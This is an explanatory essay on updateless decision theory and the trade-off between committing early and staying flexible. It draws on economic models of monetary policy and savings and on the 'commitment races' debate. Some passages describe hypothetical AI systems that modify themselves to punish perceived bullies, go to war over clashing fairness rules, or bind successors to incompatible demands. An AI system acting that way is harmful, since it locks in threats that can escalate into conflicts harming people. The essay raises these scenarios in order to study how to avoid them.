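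An agent can lose by keeping a choice open if others can exploit its flexibility. In the ten-coin model, keeping the choice between A and B open is worth $1,498.50 to an agent that commits at the start. A rival who knows that the choice is open might profit from this, perhaps with a threat that would be useless against an agent that had already chosen. If the rival can take more than $1,498.50, the agent does better to guess. An agent that understood the rival from the start could adopt a policy of guessing, so an early commitment would still be best. But an agent may have to think about the rival first, and in Soto's account, even this thinking can expose it to exploitation by a rival that can predict where the thinking will lead. The agent then has an incentive to commit before it has thought very much.

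### Learning everything and then choosing what to use

Soto argues that an agent can't escape the trade-off by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to act on, because that decision faces the same trade-off. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, the agent has already lost the strategic benefit of committing early. Otherwise, the agent has committed in advance.

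Suppose an uncommitted agent in the ten-coin model sees the fourth coin land tails, and then considers whether to disregard the result and pay. By its current beliefs, paying would cost it $100 and gain nothing, so it refuses. It would decide to pay only if it used the beliefs it had before the toss. But then it would already be treating an older set of beliefs as its evaluation prior, and it would need a reason to choose that set over the one it had before the third coin, or at the very start. It could adopt a rule for choosing among its past beliefs, but it would have to evaluate that rule by some set of beliefs too.

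Some readers of Soto's essay hoped that good engineering could prevent the problem, for example by having a separate part of the agent examine each fact before the rest sees it. Soto thought the same reasoning applied. Suppose a quarantined copy of the agent looks at each coin and passes on only the results that are safe to know. If the copy withholds the result whenever a coin lands tails, the agent can infer tails from the missing report. If it withholds every result, the agent gains nothing from the inspection.

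A reader also argued that an agent that calculates that a fact would harm it has identified a branch in which it would misuse that fact. The agent can then commit to behaving differently in that branch, and at worst it can do what it would have done in ignorance. This is a good answer for harms the agent foresees. At date 3, for example, an agent can work out that seeing the fourth coin before committing would cost it $450, and it can avoid the loss by committing to pay. But it can't recover the deals on the first three coins, and it has to choose its commitments using the beliefs it has at date 3. Soto replied that the agent must still decide in advance what to act on, and that this decision can be wrong.

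Choosing when to commit raises the same difficulty. In the version of the model where committing fixes the choice between A and B, the agent waits until t = 1 because it knows at t = 0 that one period of evidence will halve its chance of error. An agent that wrongly expected the evidence to be worthless would commit at once and get $6,000 instead of $6,300. Soto gives the example of an agent that has thought for three seconds about the danger of committing too late. Such an agent has little idea what it would miss by committing now.

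### What to update on

Many intermediate cases lie between an agent that commits to everything at the start and one that never commits. In the ten-coin model, an agent could pay Omega for any set of coins and refuse for the others, which allows 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Choosing a commitment date can produce only eleven of these, because the agent then pays for every coin after that date and none before it. Some combinations also can't be ranked by how updateless they are. For example, an agent that disregards only the third coin's result is neither more nor less updateless than one that disregards only the seventh's.

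In 2023, Soto and Demski tried to design an updateless agent whose beliefs came from a logical inductor, hoping to combine the benefits of learning with those of commitment. Soto reports that the work instead made the trade-off between them look more fundamental. The theory did not determine exactly what the agent should update on, which Soto calls a "free parameter". Demski and colleagues later wrote that the project's version of updateless decision theory "is not a very good one".

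Soto acknowledges that two researchers failing to find a solution is weak evidence that none exists, and he relies more on the regress just described. He also mentions unpublished work by a researcher known as Diffractor, which suggests that policies chosen in advance need not be very hard to compute and can do well in the long run. Those results assume that the world contains few information traps, meaning facts that are harmful to learn. If that is true, an agent could delay its commitments for a long time without losing much.

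### Doing well by one prior or by every prior

A policy that is best by the agent's own prior may do badly by a more accurate one. *Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) similarly argues that updateless decision theory identifies an optimal way of deciding for any one problem in which the agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The theory does not identify a single way that is optimal for all such problems, because someone has to supply the prior for each.

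Suppose Omega's coin has a 50 per cent chance of heads in one problem and 5 per cent in another, so the best policy is to pay in the first and refuse in the second. In both, the coin lands tails, and the agent's current beliefs include the result but not the chance it had beforehand. An updating agent can choose using those beliefs alone, but an updateless agent can't tell from them which problem it is in. Demski favours updateless decision theory but calls the need for a prior "a real cost".

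No method can make an agent behave well under every prior. One of Soto's readers gave the example of an anti-Laplacian prior, under which each head makes tails seem more likely on the next toss. If the coin favours heads, an updating agent with this prior gets further from the truth the longer it watches. Soto agreed, but said he was concerned with the priors that advanced AI systems might actually have. According to Soto, Yudkowsky thinks such systems will very likely avoid getting stuck with a bad early commitment. Soto disagrees, because he expects that in a complicated world their priors will leave out a great deal, especially about one another. He allows that an agent might notice that certain kinds of fact are usually safe to learn, and so put off committing until it knows more. But he worries that it could face the decision before then, while it still has strange beliefs about important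 matters.

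## What has economics found about commitment and flexibility?

Economists have studied a similar trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for governments, savers and firms. In their models, someone gains by committing early but loses the chance to respond to new information. Economists have also used several of these models to work out how much an earlier self should leave for a later self to decide.

### When the best plan does not survive

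Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can adopt the best available plan and later have reason to abandon it, even though its aims have not changed. The new finding, as Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, was that trouble can arise even in a society of identical households, without a greedy despot or conflicting goals among citizens.

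The usual example is a central bank. Unexpected inflation raises output for a while, because firms and workers have already agreed on wages. The bank would like to promise low inflation, wait for modest wage settlements, and then inflate. Wage-setters foresee this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets inflation without the extra output. The wage-setters play the part of Omega. By the time the bank acts, their expectations are fixed, so the bank ignores the effect its policy had on them.

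Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, use a standard model of this problem. Society's loss in a year is

(i − e − K + u)² + a × i²

where i is inflation and e is the inflation that wage-setters expected. K is the amount by which output normally falls short of its best level, u is a shock to output that the bank sees before it acts, and a measures how much society minds inflation. In the paper's numerical example, K is 1, a is 2, and u roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

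A bank that chooses freely each year, which economists call discretion, takes e as given and sets inflation at 0.5 − u/3. Wage-setters expect 0.5 per cent, so on average output gains nothing, and the expected loss is 2.17. A strict rule of zero inflation has an expected loss of 2. The best rule would set inflation at −u/3, which responds to the shock without the extra half a per cent, and its expected loss is 1.67. But Haubrich and Ritter assume that a government can only commit to simple rules, for the same reason that private contracts don't cover every contingency. That leaves a choice between zero inflation, which is better here, and discretion, which would be better if the variance of the shocks were above 1.5.

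A more recent paper, *Monetary Policy without Commitment* by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, finds that in a model of an economy with sticky prices, a lack of commitment causes a large welfare loss compared with inflation targeting.

### Conservative bankers and escape clauses

A government can also commit by choosing who will make the decisions. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Such a banker is less tempted to inflate, but does too little about unemployment after a large shock. Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight. With the numbers above, the best banker puts a weight of about 5.3 on inflation, compared with society's 2, and the expected loss falls to 1.83. A banker with an infinite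 weight would always choose zero inflation, which brings the loss back to 2. If the typical shock were twice as large, the best weight would be only about 3.1.

*Rogoff's 'Conservative' Central Banker Restored*, by Herrendorf and Lockwood, shows that appointing a conservative central banker can be worthwhile even when the government has other ways to control the central bank, such as contracts that penalise inflation. In their model, wage-setters learn something about the economic shock before they sign wage contracts, so the temptation to inflate varies from year to year.

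Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, which Haubrich and Ritter contrast with their own, adds an escape clause. The government appoints a conservative banker but keeps the power to dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. Dismissal would be worth the penalty only after an extreme shock, so in that case the banker gives way and does more to stabilise output. The government gets most of the benefit of a conservative banker without the worst of the inflexibility.

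Suppose the zero-inflation rule has a simpler escape clause that lets the bank choose freely whenever the shock is larger than 1.5 in either direction, which happens in about 13 per cent of years. Wage-setters anticipate this, but they now expect inflation of only about 0.05 per cent.

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule that responds to every shock | 0% | 1.67 |
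| Banker who gives inflation a weight of 5.3 | 0.19% | 1.83 |
| Zero inflation, except after shocks above 1.5 | 0.05% | 1.87 |
| Zero inflation always | 0% | 2.00 |
| Discretion | 0.50% | 2.17 |

The clause works only if someone can check that the shock was that large, since otherwise the bank could claim an emergency every year. *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* models this check as a costly audit. If audits are cheap enough, it is best to set a threshold with an escape clause, which lets the later decision-maker go past the threshold only after an audit. If audits are expensive, it may be better to audit only intermediate actions. But a threshold with an escape clause is always best if the principal, who sets the limits, cannot commit to an inefficient response after the audit.

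Leaving the clause to the bank's own judgement is also risky because, if wage-setters expect the bank to use it often, they will ask for higher wages, which makes using it more tempting. Their expectation may then cause the inflation that the rule was supposed to prevent.

### How much choice should a saver keep?

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) ask which options an earlier self should leave open when it expects its later self to be both tempted and better informed. In their model, a person divides a sum between spending c now and savings k for later, after learning a taste shock θ that measures how valuable current spending is. A high θ might reflect an urgent repair. The earlier self wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W give the utility of spending now and later. The later self maximises θU(c) + βW(k), with β between 0 and 1, so it gives the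 future too little weight. A lower β means a stronger temptation.

Only the later self observes the shock θ, and it may exaggerate. The earlier self can therefore only remove options in advance and let the later self choose from the rest. If an outsider could verify the shock, the earlier self could instead sign a contract specifying how much to spend in each case.

Suppose the person has 100 units, both utilities are logarithms, β is 0.5, and θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The earlier self would like to spend 33.3 after the low shock and 60 after the high one. With every option open, the later self would spend 50 and 75 instead.

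Offering only the two ideal amounts doesn't work. When θ is 0.5, the later self prefers whichever option has the larger product of spending and savings. Spending 33.3 and saving 66.7 gives a product of about 2,222, while spending 60 and saving 40 gives 2,400. The later self would therefore spend 60 even when its need was low. To prevent this, the earlier self has to make the low option more attractive or the high one less so. The best pair of amounts is 37.5 and 62.5, for which the two products are equal. (When the later self is indifferent, it is assumed to choose what the earlier self wants.)

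The last column below gives the wealth that would make the earlier self equally well off if it could write a contract based on the shock.

| Options left open | Spending after low and high shock | Equivalent wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Contract based on the shock (not available) | 33.3 and 60 | 100 |
| Spend 37.5 or 62.5 | 37.5 and 62.5 | 99.8 |
| Spend anything up to 60 | 50 and 60 | 97.9 |
| Spend exactly 50 | 50 and 50 | 96.7 |
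| Spend anything | 50 and 75 | 94.6 |

A complete commitment to spending 50 is better than no commitment, but offering the right pair of options achieves nearly the ideal outcome. How much choice to leave depends on the strength of the temptation. If β is at least 0.575, the later self will choose correctly between the two ideal amounts. If β is between one third and 0.575, the earlier self should still offer two options but must adjust the amounts. If β is one third or less, telling the shocks apart would require too much spending, so a single option of 50 is best. Amador and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any two shocks, and that the cutoff for offering a single option is the ratio of the low shock to the high one.

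### When a minimum-savings rule is enough

Many pension systems in effect force people to save a minimum amount and let them decide about the rest. Amador and colleagues show that when the taste shock can take any value in a bounded range, the best arrangement always includes such a minimum, which binds for the highest shocks. A later self with shock θ makes the same choices as the earlier self would with shock θ/β. If β is 0.8 and the largest possible shock is 1.5, a later self with a shock above 1.2 wants to spend more than the earlier self would choose at any possible shock. Letting these later selves spend different amounts has no benefit, because all of them would spend too much.

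The best minimum also binds for some shocks below 1.2. Let θp be the shock at which it starts to bind. When θp lies inside the range of possible shocks, it satisfies

θp/β = the average of all shocks above θp

If every shock between 0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely and β is 0.8, the cutoff θp is 1, because the average shock above 1 is 1.25, which equals 1/0.8. With logarithmic utility and 100 units to spend or save, the person must save at least 44.4. People with shocks below 1 choose to save more than this. Everyone else spends 55.6, the amount the earlier self would choose for a shock of 1.25. As β falls, temptation increases, so the minimum rises and fewer people choose freely. The minimum is 48.3 when β is 0.6. When β is 0.5, it is 50 and binds for everyone.

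It remains to be shown that the earlier self should not also remove some options below the cap, as it did in the two-shock example. Let f be the probability density of the taste shock and F(θ) the probability that the shock is no greater than θ. A minimum-savings rule is the best possible arrangement if and only if

F(θ) + (1 − β) × θ × f(θ)

never decreases as θ rises towards θp. In effect, high shocks must not become rare too quickly. At a β of 0.8, the density may fall by up to about 6 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in θ.

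To see why, suppose the earlier self removes a small range of spending levels. People who would have chosen an amount in that range move to one of its ends. Those who move down are better off by the earlier self's standards, and those who move up are worse off. If the density falls steeply, more people are near the bottom of the range and move down, so removing it helps. In the two-shock example, all the probability is on two values, so removing the amounts between 37.5 and 62.5 was worthwhile. With three possible shocks, it can be best to include an option that wastes some of the money, so that people with other shocks aren't tempted to choose it.

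The condition holds for almost any distribution if temptation is mild. When it holds, a person can achieve the best result with an ordinary illiquid savings account. Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. In that case, the minimum-savings rule becomes a cap on spending.

### Limits on governments

Amador and colleagues relate their work to that of Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), who reach a similar result for monetary policy. In their model, the central bank has private information about the economy and is tempted to inflate. The best arrangement is a cap on inflation, below which the bank may do as it likes. The bank should get less discretion as the temptation becomes more severe relative to the importance of its information, and none if the temptation is severe and the information unimportant.

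The timing of a rule matters more when shocks persist. If each period's shock is independent of the last, the results on saving extend to many periods, and the same kind of minimum applies in each. Halac and Yared, in a 2014 paper, study a government that is biased towards current spending and privately observes shocks that tend to last, so a high need for spending this year makes a high need next year more likely. They find that the rule that looks best at the start uses future discretion as an incentive for restraint today, so the limits on a government depend on its past shocks. Once today's decision has passed, that incentive can no longer affect it, so a planner with the same aims who chose a new rule then would choose a different one.

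### When to commit

So far, the earlier self has decided only how much to commit to. Haubrich and Ritter ask when a government should commit if it can wait and still commit later. In their basic model, a commitment to zero inflation is permanent, and the government sees this year's shock before it decides whether to commit.

In the numerical example, a government that had to choose between zero inflation forever and discretion forever would choose zero inflation whatever this year's shock was. When it can wait, it commits only if the shock is between −1.02 and 1.02. After a larger shock, which occurs about 30 per cent of the time, it keeps its discretion for another year. If it compared only this year's losses, it would prefer zero inflation for any shock up to about 1.22. Between 1.02 and 1.22, it waits despite a higher loss this year, because next year may bring a large shock that it will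 want to respond to.

Waiting has value here because the rule is incomplete, so the government may regret adopting it. More uncertainty increases that value. When Haubrich and Ritter raise the variance of the shocks by 10 per cent, the government commits only when the shock is within 0.957 of zero, and waits about 35 per cent of the time. Even so, the chance of going five years without committing is only about half a per cent.

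In models where adopting or abandoning a rule is costly, a government tends to keep whichever arrangement it already has. A government with a rule will tolerate some bad years before abandoning it, and one with discretion will delay adopting a rule. Two governments in the same circumstances may therefore follow different policies because of their different histories.

The closest economic counterpart to choosing a commitment date is a firm's choice of whether to act before it knows the demand for its product. *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (Spencer and Brander, 1992) studies this choice for firms with few competitors. A firm that commits early to a large output can make its rival produce less, but it may produce too much or too little for the market.

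In a simple example, uncertainty about demand determines whether a firm should commit early or wait. Two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 24 + z minus their total output, where z is a demand shock that averages zero. If the first firm commits to its output before it knows z, and its rival chooses after learning both z and that output, the first firm should produce 12 units, which gives it an expected profit of 72. If the first firm waits, both firms learn z and then choose their outputs at the same time, and each earns (24 + z)²/9.

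If z is equally likely to be 6 or −6, waiting is worth 68 on average, less than the 72 from moving first, so the firm should move first. If z is equally likely to be 12 or −12, waiting is worth 80 and the firm should wait. In general, if m is the average profit per unit before subtracting either firm's output, and σ² is the variance of the shock, moving first is worth m²/8 and waiting is worth (m² + σ²)/9. The firm should move first only if σ² is less than m²/8, which is 72 in this example.

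Suppose the firm could commit in advance to a schedule, producing (24 + z)/2 units for each value of z, with the rival still responding to that output. Its expected profit would be 76.5 with the smaller shocks and 90 with the larger ones, in both cases more than it would earn by waiting or by committing to a single quantity. Like the agent in the ten-coin model, the firm has a reason to wait only if it cannot commit to a flexible policy.

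### Applying the results to an updateless agent

An updateless agent with unlimited foresight can choose a policy that responds to anything it observes, like a saver who can write a contract based on the shock, so it does not need minimum-savings rules or inflation caps. In the economic models, commitments are partial because some information is private or because contracts have to be simple. An agent that can't work out a complete policy faces a similar restriction. It could still limit what its later self may do, for example by ruling out paying Omega more than a certain sum, and leave the rest open. It should give its later self more discretion where it expects to learn more.

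The agent could also add an escape clause, but it must choose the trigger carefully. Allowing itself to refuse Omega whenever payment seems pointless would undo the commitment, because payment always seems pointless after tails. The commitment would survive a clause that lets the agent refuse if the coin turns out to have two tails, provided that Omega rewards agents for what they would do with a fair coin.

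These models are less helpful when the earlier self may be mistaken about the world. In Amador and colleagues' model, the earlier self knows which shocks are possible, how likely each one is and how strongly its later self will be tempted. The two selves disagree in a known direction, and the model treats the earlier self as right. In Lizard World, the later self is right about which world it is in, while the earlier self may have given the lizards far too much weight.

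How much choice the earlier self should leave open can depend heavily on its beliefs about rare events. Amador and colleagues consider shocks with no upper limit that follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a shock larger than x times the smallest possible one is 1/x^α. With β at 0.8, the earlier self should leave every option open if α is below 5, and only one option if α is above 5. At exactly 5 it is indifferent, so a small mistake about α near that value does little harm. But raising α from 4 to 6, which lowers the chance of a shock more than twice the smallest from about 6 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, is enough to change the best policy from leaving every option open to leaving only one.

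## Do rivals make it pay to commit earlier?

In the ten-coin model, an agent that waited lost some of Omega's deals, but no one else exploited the delay. A rival that can foresee the agent's decisions may exploit it, just as a firm that lets its competitor set output first may end up with a smaller market share.

The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. Suppose the agent's payoffs are:

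| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes straight | 1 | −10 |
| Agent swerves | 0 | −1 |

If the agent assigns probability p to the rival swerving, going straight is worth p − 10(1 − p) and swerving is worth −(1 − p). Going straight is better if p is above 0.9. An agent with a prior of p = 0.95 values a commitment to go straight at 0.45 and a commitment to swerve at −0.05, so it commits to going straight.

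If the rival also starts at 0.95, it makes the same commitment, and both get −10. Both calculated correctly, but each was 95 per cent confident of something that was not going to happen and committed before it could find out.

### The price of waiting

The agent could instead wait and swerve only if it sees that the rival has committed to going straight. If the rival ignores the agent's plans, waiting is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90, twice as much as committing. But as Soto points out in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a rival that learns of this plan will go straight, because it knows the agent will give way.

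Let r be the chance that the rival can predict the agent's plan and choose the best reply to it. Such a rival swerves if the agent has committed to going straight, and goes straight if the agent waits. Any other rival swerves with probability 0.95, as before. Then

committing is worth r + 0.45(1 − r)

waiting is worth −r + 0.90(1 − r)

and committing is better once r is above about 18 per cent. One of Soto's readers noted that such commitments help only against rivals that predict better than chance, and that an agent can use random numbers to make itself hard to predict. An agent that kept r low enough in this way could afford to wait.

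A rival can also change the best time to commit in the ten-coin model. In the version where committing fixes the choice between A and B, waiting until t = 1 was worth $300 more than committing at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival commits before t = 1 and then extracts $4,000 from the agent. The expected loss from waiting is $400, which exceeds the $300 gain, so the agent should commit immediately and guess between A and B.

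Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this pressure can set off a race. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how the available options came about. Unless their reputation matters enough, such agents threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control the other. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which a pot of money grows as two players pass it back and forth, but each would rather take it now than let the other take it next. The agents would do better as a group if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. Kokotajlo expects them to commit much earlier than they otherwise would, even after weighing the benefits of further thought.

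### Thinking as a form of learning

In Kokotajlo's account, who commits first depends on which of the other agents' commitments each agent knows about when it makes its own, not on clock time. An agent that commits on Tuesday can beat one that committed on Monday if the Monday agent had already worked out what the Tuesday agent would do and decided to give way.

An agent can therefore lose its advantage without observing anything. Soto points out that thinking about what a rival might do amounts to roughly simulating it, and that even basic reasoning about the incentives can reveal something about the rival's strategy. Suppose an agent starts at 0.95 and could work out for certain, in an hour of thinking, whether the rival will go straight. It will swerve if it finds that the rival will go straight. A rival that can predict this has a reason to go straight, so the agent may prefer to commit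 before doing that thinking.

It then acts on a less informed prior than it could have. With an hour's thought, it might have noticed that the rival was in the same position and likely to reason the same way, in which case 0.95 was far too high. Kokotajlo argues that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents that expect rivals have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible. That favours an evaluation prior close to the agent's earliest beliefs.

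The outcome then depends on what those beliefs happen to be. If two agents commit before learning anything about each other, small differences can matter a great deal:

| Chance each gives the other of swerving | What they do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | Both go straight | −10 and −10 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | Only the more confident agent goes straight | 1 and −1 |
| 0.85 and 0.85 | Both swerve | 0 and 0 |

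Commitments meant for self-defence can also conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. They use different formulas for a fair division, so when they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying and they go to war. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they discover that the two demands are incompatible.

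### Rivals that will not give way

A 2023 forum essay, *Open-minded updatelessness*, considers a version of Chicken in which the agent, Alice, faces a predictor that moves first but foresees how she will respond. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would go straight regardless, and goes straight if she would give way. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight.

Let s be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy. With the payoffs above, a policy of always going straight is worth (1 − s) − 10s. A policy of giving way is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor then go straight. Going straight is the better policy if s is below 2/11.

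Suppose s is 0.1, so that going straight is worth −0.1. If Alice follows this policy and then sees the predictor go straight, she knows it is crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. An updating agent would now swerve and lose 1, but an updateless Alice goes straight and loses 10. If her 0.1 was a careless guess and a better judgement would have been 0.3, she should have adopted the policy of giving way. This is lock-in again, but here the prospect of facing a rival gave her a reason to fix her prior early.

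Crazy predictors may be rational. The essay suggests that some might have committed based on ideas of fairness that Alice has never considered. One commenter added that, for Alice, a normal rival that committed first is no different from a crazy one. If so, the more agents join the race, the higher s should be, and the less Alice gains by joining. But an agent that commits in a hurry may not have thought of this.

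The essay proposes that Alice should revise her prior when she becomes aware of a kind of rival she had not imagined. In the discussion, Kokotajlo objected that rivals could then race to act "crazy" to influence the revision.

### Must the later agent yield?

Committing first helps only if others respond by giving way. One of Soto's readers suggested that an agent facing a rival committed to going straight should also go straight, just often enough to make the rival regret its commitment.

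In Alice's game, suppose she goes straight with probability q when the predictor does. The predictor can foresee q but not the result of her random choice. A normal predictor expects 1 − 11q from going straight and −1 from swerving, so a q slightly above 2/11 is enough to make it swerve. With that q, Alice still gets 1 against a normal predictor, and her average loss against a crazy one falls from 10 to about 2.6. If s is above zero, this policy is better than always going straight, and it is better than giving way as long as s is below about 0.55. If Alice would also agree to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 0 to each player on average, she could deter the predictor from going straight with a q just above 1/11.

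If agents generally responded like this, rivals would gain nothing by committing early to an aggressive policy. This is a strong reply to the idea that the first to commit must win. But Alice's best policy still depends on s. Soto also questions why the rival should adapt to Alice's idea of fairness when it could adopt a policy of punishing agents whose ideas of fairness differ too much from its own. Alice has to judge which is more likely, possibly with very little information.

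An April 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), argued instead that agents are under no real time pressure, because an agent can think as long as it likes, provided it commits before it simulates its rival and before its own reasoning takes too much computation for others to simulate. The post also proposed graded penalties to limit the damage when demands conflict. Suppose each side demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a point more of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. Under the same rule, two sides that each demanded 60 per cent, as in DiGiovanni's example, would keep only 20 per cent each.

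The post's author soon became less confident. One worry was that an agent might accidentally imagine its rival too accurately while deciding what to commit to. The author still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working, but three days later described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment to yield to any rival that committed without foreseeing the exception. Such rivals would have made their demands anyway, so the exception does not encourage them, and it avoids a damaging fight. But if agents adopt this exception, a rival that has not thought far enough ahead to expect it benefits from making an unyielding demand, so the exception again rewards ignorance. The author still thought that graded penalties might stop a small conflict from becoming a disaster.

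### Will advanced agents agree not to race?

Another of Soto's readers proposed that agents should always use what they learn by calculation, and be updateless only about what they observe. An agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto accepted that this could work if every agent refrained from exploiting what others learn by thinking, and said he would follow such a norm if he were very sure that the others would. But he did not think advanced AI systems were very likely to converge on this norm, because they might start with quite different priors and commit before their beliefs converged.

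Greater intelligence might not solve the problem. Getting better at Go helps a player beat a given human, but not a copy of itself. Soto argues that cooperation may be more like playing against a copy, because more capable agents can find better ways to coordinate but also better ways to get a slightly larger share.

In the essay, Soto said it did not look "very likely" (above 80 per cent) that most superintelligences would converge on one clearly specified degree of updatelessness, that this degree would be high, or that such systems would easily avoid commitment races when dealing with each other directly. He thought these outcomes were unlikely (below 50 per cent). These figures are upper limits based on his judgement and do not imply that disaster is likely. In the comments, he said that successful coordination in direct dealings might be one of the more likely outcomes on his list, and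 that almost all deliberation is probably mostly safe. Kokotajlo was also not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but argued that they deserve more thought because the stakes are high.

### Commitments that are safe to make early

Some commitments may be worth making early even if agents never agree on a prior. The main candidates are safe Pareto improvements, which DiGiovanni describes as changes to how agents bargain that make them all better off, whatever their original strategies.

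In Chicken, two agents might arrange that if both go straight, each will take a loss of 2 instead of crashing. Two agents that start at 0.95 then lose 2 each instead of 10, and the outcomes for the other pairs in the table stay the same. Neither agent needs to know the other's prior or share its view of what is fair.

This works only if both agents keep choosing as if they would lose 10 in a crash. If they took the smaller loss into account, going straight would be better whenever p was above 0.5. Two agents that start at 0.85 would then both go straight and lose 2, when they would otherwise both have swerved and lost nothing. A careless attempt to make conflict less harmful could therefore draw more agents into the race.

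Recent work has looked at how to implement these arrangements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that use commitments others can verify afterwards. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which also published DiGiovanni's agenda, held a workshop in February on how AI companies might make such improvements more likely (*Summer Update 2026*, 2026). DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people involved in their decisions, might lock in incompatible commitments first.

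## Should the prior be the agent's beliefs at its creation, or older than the agent?

Rivals give an agent reasons to commit early, and some of those reasons apply even before the agent exists. Whoever builds an agent may first predict what it will do, and build it only if they approve. The agent's policy then has consequences before it is created, so the agent may do better with an evaluation prior older than itself.

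The prior could date from any of three times. A prior from before the agent's creation leaves open whether the agent will exist. At its creation, the agent can tell that it exists but may know little else. Shortly afterwards, it also knows the basic facts of its world, such as that it lives on Earth and not in Lizard World.

### Planting flowers

The case for a prior older than the agent comes from Planting Flowers, an example in Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function, so it may not care about flowers. The creator examines the agent's code carefully and runs it only if they can predict that it will plant flowers. Planting lowers the agent's utility, but never existing would lower it more.

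Suppose the agent values existing at 10 and never existing at 0, and planting reduces its utility by 3. If the prior assigns probability 1 to the agent's existence, a policy of not planting is worth 10 and a policy of planting is worth 7, so the agent doesn't plant. If the prior leaves the agent's existence open, planting is still worth 7, but not planting is worth 0 because the creator never runs an agent with that policy, so the agent plants. A creator who predicts well will run only agents whose prior leaves their existence open.

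If the creator predicts the agent correctly with probability a, planting is worth 7a and not planting 10(1 − a), so planting is better whenever a is above 10/17, or about 59 per cent. The answer also depends on how much the agent values a world without itself. If it values such a world at more than 7, perhaps because someone else would pursue the same goals there, it has no reason to plant even when the prediction is perfect.

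Demski's agent chooses its policy using a logical inductor that has run only briefly. In this case, it must choose before the inductor has worked out that the agent exists. Stopping the inductor sooner may not be enough, because the agent could infer its own existence from axioms about itself or data from its sensors, and starting the inductor with either might seem very reasonable. Even the agent's first beliefs may then be too late to use as the prior.

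### Knowing that one exists

*You're in Newcomb's Box*, an older forum post, gives a similar example with a person in place of the program. Two boxes hold $100 each, and you may take both or only the second. You then learn that a god called Prometheus looked through blueprints for human embryos and created only those he guessed would grow into people who take one box. You can see that you already exist, and taking both boxes gets you an extra $100.

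The post then extends the reasoning to natural selection. You exist because your ancestors had many children, so perhaps any theory that recommends taking one box also recommends having as many children as possible, even by cheating or violence. The post's author found this conclusion repugnant and asked readers to refute it.

Several readers replied that natural selection doesn't work by predicting what anyone will do. It leaves behind the descendants of those who reproduced, and deciding not to have children does not make your own birth any less likely. This reply works even for a prior that doesn't assume you exist. If the agent in Demski's example has a 50 per cent chance of existing whatever its policy is, not planting has an expected value of 5 and planting 3.5, so the agent chooses not to plant, just as it would if it were certain to exist. An older prior changes the decision only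 if the agent's existence depends on its policy.

With Prometheus it does, so people who want to take both boxes need a different reply. One reader imagined a Prometheus who creates only people who would choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. This reader would take the million, because he already knew that he existed and what he was like. The post's author thought that similar reasoning would justify taking both boxes in any version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where a predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects you to leave the smaller prize in the other. Someone who pays Omega after seeing tails already lets a possibility they know is not actual affect what they do, so they need some further reason to treat their own existence differently.

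The self-mutilation example does show how much an agent could lose by following this policy. With the numbers above, an agent that leaves its existence open will accept any demand that harms it by less than 10 if it can't exist otherwise, so it could end up with a life barely worth having.

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post by a decision theorist, makes a similar objection to functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless theory. In its example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under the theory he should have children. If a life without children is worth 10 and a life with them is worth 1, he gets 1, while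 someone who just compared the two lives would get 10. The man's existence depends on his choice only because he and his father decide in the same way, not because anyone predicts it.

The same post says of a person being blackmailed, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", and one could say the same about not existing. Its author admits, however, that neither side in the blackmail case can prove its judgement correct from neutral premises. An updateless agent would reply that it is choosing a policy both for the case where it is created and for the case where it isn't.

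### How far back to go

Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* criticises this search for an earlier standpoint. Wyeth talked with many updateless decision theorists over a week and reported that they disagreed about how far back an agent should go. He thought the strongest view, and perhaps the original one, was that the agent should go as far back as possible, even to before its creation, in case someone reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it.

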